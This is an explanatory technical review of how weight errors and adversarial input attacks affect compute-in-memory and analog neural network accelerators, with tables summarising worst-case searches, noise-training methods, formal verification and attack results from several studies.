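*Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) describes a search for the combination of weight errors that leaves the fewest test images correctly classified. Each weight can be wrong by up to 0.03 in either direction, the usual limit after write-verify.

The number of correct images changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The search replaces it with a margin for each image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, or zero if the image is already wrong. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the search raise accuracy, so this is presumably a slip.) Gradient descent then adjusts the errors, while the trained weights stay fixed, to minimize

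c × (sum of the margins) + (largest error − 0.03)

A large c favours wrong answers and lets the errors grow. The search tries different values of c to find the largest that keeps every error within 0.03, which takes about as much computing as training the network.

| Network and data set | Accuracy without errors | Worst of 100,000 random draws | Worst case found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
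| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the random draws took 160 days of computing and the search took two days. In the damaged LeNet, most weights had either no error or the full 0.03. The network labelled almost every digit as a 1, but it labelled many real 1s as 2s or 3s. Its average confidence was 0.90 when it was wrong and 0.47 when it was right, so rejecting low-confidence answers would not have caught the failure.

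Small errors can do this much harm because they add up. In a column of 512 weights, suppose each weight is wrong by 0.03 and every input is at full size. The errors typically sum to about 0.7 (0.03 × √512) if their signs are random, but to 15.4 if they all have the harmful sign.

Neither of the usual remedies fully solves the problem. Yan, Hu and Shi tried both ordinary training with random noise and adversarial training, which finds the most harmful errors at each step and trains the network with them in place. The table shows the worst-case accuracy the search found after each kind of training, averaged over three runs.

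| Network and data set | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 7.35% | 18.58% | 98.26% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 4.27% | 63.71% | 67.09% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 32.84% | 34.84% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00% | 3.57% | 7.41% |

Adversarial training works for the smallest network, but on ResNet-18 its advantage over training with random noise is smaller than the variation between runs. Writing the weights more precisely helps. With ordinary training, ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays within 5 points of its error-free accuracy if no weight is off by more than 0.005. Adversarial training relaxes that limit to 0.008. Both limits are much stricter than the usual 0.03, and writing that precisely would take far longer. On Tiny ImageNet, even a limit of 0.001 left worst-case accuracy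 below 20%.

### Would chance ever produce them?

A year later, Yan, Qin and colleagues estimated the probability of such a worst case at below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, and said engineers can safely ignore it under natural conditions. Qin and colleagues, from the same research group, still use the search to argue that average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, but concede that the extreme combinations "may be exceedingly rare".

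The probability estimate has no derivation, but the 512-weight column makes it plausible. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, all 512 have the harmful sign with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. A total error half as large requires at least 384 harmful signs, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁸. These probabilities are for one column, and a network has thousands of columns.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A change in temperature shifts many cells together, but there is no reason to expect those shifts to match the pattern of signs that harms a particular network. An attacker who could write to the cells could choose that pattern, so the search is more informative about attacks than about chance errors.

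Yan and colleagues conclude that random sampling may not be adequate quality control and that makers may have to test every chip. Their random draws support this better than their search does. The worst of 100,000 draws lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 26 points on ImageNet and 40 on Tiny ImageNet, and a maker of 100,000 chips should expect to ship one that bad. Random draws can show that failures are rare, but not that they are impossible. If 100,000 independent draws contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, provided the error model is right.

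### The accuracy of the worst one per cent

The k-th percentile accuracy is the accuracy that a network exceeds in all but the worst k% of random draws of the errors. To estimate it for k = 1, Yan, Qin and colleagues draw the errors 10,000 times, measure the accuracy each time and take the 100th lowest result. They put the uncertainty of this estimate at about 0.9 points.

A manufacturer can use this number to predict how many chips will fail a given accuracy test after writing. However, it doesn't show whether the worst 1% are just below the threshold or useless. One failure in a hundred may also be far too many for a safety-critical product, and estimating a rate of one in a million takes millions of draws.

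TRICE is a training method meant to raise the percentile accuracy. It replaces the Gaussian noise of ordinary noise training with right-censored Gaussian noise, in which any error above a threshold is set to the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a threshold of two standard deviations, a draw of 0.25 becomes 0.2, while a draw of −0.25 stays the same.

TRICE also searches for the best noise strength during training. It trains three copies of the network with different strengths. After every epoch, it estimates each copy's 1st percentile accuracy from 300 draws, copies the best network's weights to the others, and narrows the range of strengths around the one that network used. Once all three use the same strength, it keeps only one copy.

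The table gives LeNet's 1st-percentile accuracy on handwritten digits. The paper states the errors in units of one cell level, and the first column converts them to a share of the largest weight, for 4-bit weights stored in two cells each.

| Typical weight error | No noise in training | Ordinary noise training | TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 70.72% | 95.59% | 95.99% |
| 4.1% | 38.15% | 87.60% | 90.58% |
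| 5.5% | 19.81% | 66.04% | 77.82% |
| 8.2% | 8.58% | 23.09% | 38.51% |

TRICE's largest gain, 15 points, comes where the network is too inaccurate to use, and it adds up to about 3 points where the network still works well. On CIFAR-10, its largest gains over ordinary noise training were 25 points for VGG-8 and 26 points for ResNet-18. TRICE also helped on simulated ferroelectric transistors, whose errors are larger at the middle levels than at the extremes.

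The results are more convincing than the theory behind them. Yan, Qin and colleagues approximate the loss as f + f′Δ + ½f″Δ², where Δ is the error in one weight, f′ is the slope and f″ is the curvature. They conclude that percentile accuracy improves when the slope is steep, and that noise with a non-zero average makes the slope steeper. But their derivation treats the bell curve of errors as flat, which is reasonable only in a narrow range around zero.

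A steeper slope raises the loss in the tail. With f = 0.1, f″ = 20 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the 99th percentile of the loss is 0.76 when the slope is 0 and 0.88 when it is 1.

Censoring at two standard deviations also changes the noise very little, altering only about 2% of the draws and shifting their average by less than 1% of a standard deviation. Some of the gain probably comes from tuning the noise strength, which the ordinary method sets equal to the chip's. On LeNet, the automatic search beat hand-picked settings for the same censored noise by up to 10 points. In a direct comparison, right-censored noise beat four alternatives by at least 8.76 points, but the theory doesn't explain why censoring the right side should work better than censoring the left.

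*Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023) later combined the censored noise with adversarial training. Its method, A-TRICE, targets the extreme worst case instead of the percentile and raises accuracy in that case by up to 33%.

### Proving a bound instead of sampling

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every error within a given range. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 130-nanometre analog circuit that is not a memory array. It stores each 6-bit weight digitally, and the stored bits switch on transistors that scale a current. Manufacturing shifts the properties of these transistors, and two circuit-wide parameters explain most of the resulting change in output.

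The method simulates one neuron and fits a polynomial in the two parameters for each of the 64 possible weight values. It then passes a set of possible values through the network instead of a single number. Each set is a polynomial zonotope, written as a centre plus terms that contain shared factors between −1 and 1.

The earlier two-weight example shows why the factors need to be shared. Suppose one manufacturing factor a, between −1 and 1, turns the weights into 0.5 + 0.05a and −0.25 − 0.1a. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1, the products are 0.1 + 0.01a and −0.025 − 0.01a. Their sum is 0.075 for every value of a. A method that treated the variations in the two weights as independent would allow any output from 0.055 to 0.095.

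The exact set becomes too complicated after a ReLU, so the method replaces it with a slightly larger set that contains it. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final set, the method has verified that input. The table shows the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and verified when the two parameters can vary by one, two or three standard deviations (σ).

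| Task | Accuracy without variation | Verified within 1σ | Within 2σ | Within 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| Digits, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

These figures are lower bounds on accuracy. Every chip may still classify an unverified input correctly, because the sets are larger than necessary. At three standard deviations, the bounds are too loose to be very useful. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues say that circuits within two standard deviations make up about 95% of production, but if the two parameters vary independently, only about 91% of circuits have both in that range.

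The guarantee applies to the fitted model, not to the circuit itself. In detailed circuit simulations, 97.8% to 99.5% of outputs fell inside the computed sets. The model leaves out noise and differences between neighbouring transistors. Verification takes 1 to 10 seconds per input after 12 minutes of preparation, while 1,000 circuit simulations of the convolutional network take almost a day.

The networks are tiny. The fully connected digit network reads 14 × 14 pixel images and has 2,060 weights. Verification methods can handle much larger networks, but the errors in this circuit grow so much from layer to layer that the bounds become uninformative.

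A memory array would be harder still to verify, because each cell has its own error and there are far more than two parameters. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with errors of up to 0.03, the search found one combination of errors that makes every answer wrong, so no sound method could verify any image, even with better bounds.

### Attacks on the input

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, usually too little to mislead a person, to make the network give a wrong answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, changes every pixel's value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Each pixel must stay within a limit ε of its original value.

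These attacks work because, like the worst-case weight errors, they combine many tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If every value matters equally, changing each one slightly in the harmful direction has about 55 times (√3,072) the effect of changing them in random directions. An attacker who gets a quarter of the directions wrong loses half the effect, but can recover it by doubling ε, the size of each change.

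In 2024, IBM researchers tested attacks on a small ResNet running on the 64-core PCM chip. They had trained the network with weight noise to classify CIFAR-10 images. They used PGD and two attacks that need no gradients, Square and OnePixel. Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss, while OnePixel alters a tiny part of the image. They measured the success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into mistakes.

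The original floating-point network was the easiest to fool. Noise training made it harder to fool even in software, and a digital version with 4-bit weights was harder still. The chip resisted all three attacks best. However, the researchers designed the attacks on the chip using a software model of it, while they tailored the attacks on each digital version to that exact version.

In another test, the attacker had full access to the chip. The attacker recorded the inputs to every layer and estimated the stored weights by sending 2,000 random inputs through each array. Software then used these measurements to compute the gradients for PGD. PGD and OnePixel both succeeded more often this way than when the attacker had only the software model, but less often than the same attacks on the digital version.

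This resistance comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The chip classified 84.31% of them correctly, 4.11 percentage points less than the original network in software. An attack's success rate doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. If an attack succeeded on half of the images that the software network classifies correctly, it would have to succeed on less than about 48% of those that the chip classifies correctly for the chip to get more of the attacked images right than the software.

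A malicious input made for one chip is less effective against another, because every chip has its own programming errors. The IBM team argues that this makes it harder to attack many chips.

### Which noise makes attacks harder

The IBM team simulated the chip with one noise source at a time, each set to reduce accuracy by 5%. Noise added to the outputs protected the network better than noise in the weights. It made no difference whether the noise stayed fixed or changed during operation. The real chip, which has both output and weight noise, was harder to fool than the simulation with only weight noise and easier to fool than the one with only output noise.

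The researchers think output noise protects better because its size doesn't depend on the input. The test can't confirm this, because the two noise sources also differ in where the noise enters. It does show that an error doesn't have to keep changing randomly to offer protection. A fixed error probably helps mainly when the attacker's copy of the network doesn't include it.

The researchers also simulated the much larger RoBERTa, and the simulated chip was again harder to fool than the digital versions. They expect this protection to shrink as chips become more accurate and suggest that designers could deliberately add a little noise.

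### A defence, or an obstacle for the attacker?

Analog noise mostly hinders attackers, but its effect depends heavily on what they know. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) reports earlier simulations of a ResNet-20 on ReRAM arrays with wire resistance and nonlinear cells. The table shows the network's accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images for the least accurate of the three array designs. Without an attack, the network scored 92.44% on digital hardware and 88.34% on this array.

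| Attack | Digital hardware | Analog array, attacker unaware of it | Analog array, attacker has a matching array |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the network's weights, ε = 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| PGD with the network's weights, ε = 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| PGD on copies trained from the network's outputs, ε = 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

In the first row, the array gains 35 points against an unaware attacker but only 9 against an informed one. In the last row, an informed attacker does more damage to the array than an attacker does to digital hardware. On ImageNet, the gain against PGD with ε = 1/255 fell from 9.9 points to 0.4.

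The Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, gave a similar result, so hiding gradients isn't the whole explanation. When the attacker could query only a digital copy, accuracy under attack was 9.29% on digital hardware and 71.18% on the array. When the attacker could query the array itself, a different one of the three array designs did no better than digital hardware, though that test allowed only 30 queries because simulating the array was slow. Rounding the input images to 4 bits on digital hardware protected about as well as the least accurate array when the attacker was unaware of the defence.

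An attack designed for the wrong analog hardware can be less effective than one that assumes digital hardware. On the most accurate of the three arrays, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 17.56% when the attacker assumed digital hardware, but only to 43.45% when the attacker modeled a much less accurate array. Keeping the design secret could therefore slow attackers down until they get hold of a chip.

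Roy and colleagues simulated distortions that are the same every time, which an attacker can learn by probing the array. The IBM chip also has noise that changes between readings, which may explain why some protection remained even when the attacker had full access. But an attacker can reduce that noise by averaging the gradient over many runs of the same image, and the IBM team doesn't describe doing this. The chip is therefore probably less protected than the results suggest, and designers shouldn't rely on this protection for security.

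The standard defence, adversarial training on altered images, doesn't combine easily with analog hardware. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which networks trained this way lost about twice as much accuracy on unaltered images as ordinary networks did when moved to analog arrays. The adversarially trained networks have weaker internal signals relative to the noise.

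The analog arrays added 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy against PGD attacks, but only when the attacks changed the images more than the attacks used in training had. The arrays made the networks less robust to weak Square attacks but added 20 to 30 points against strong ones. In all these tests, the attacker did not know about the analog hardware. Tao and colleagues suggest training against weaker attacks than usual and letting the arrays' errors provide the rest of the protection. This can match the robustness of stronger training while keeping more accuracy on unaltered images, but it could fail against an attacker who has the chip, because it depends on the attacker not knowing the hardware.
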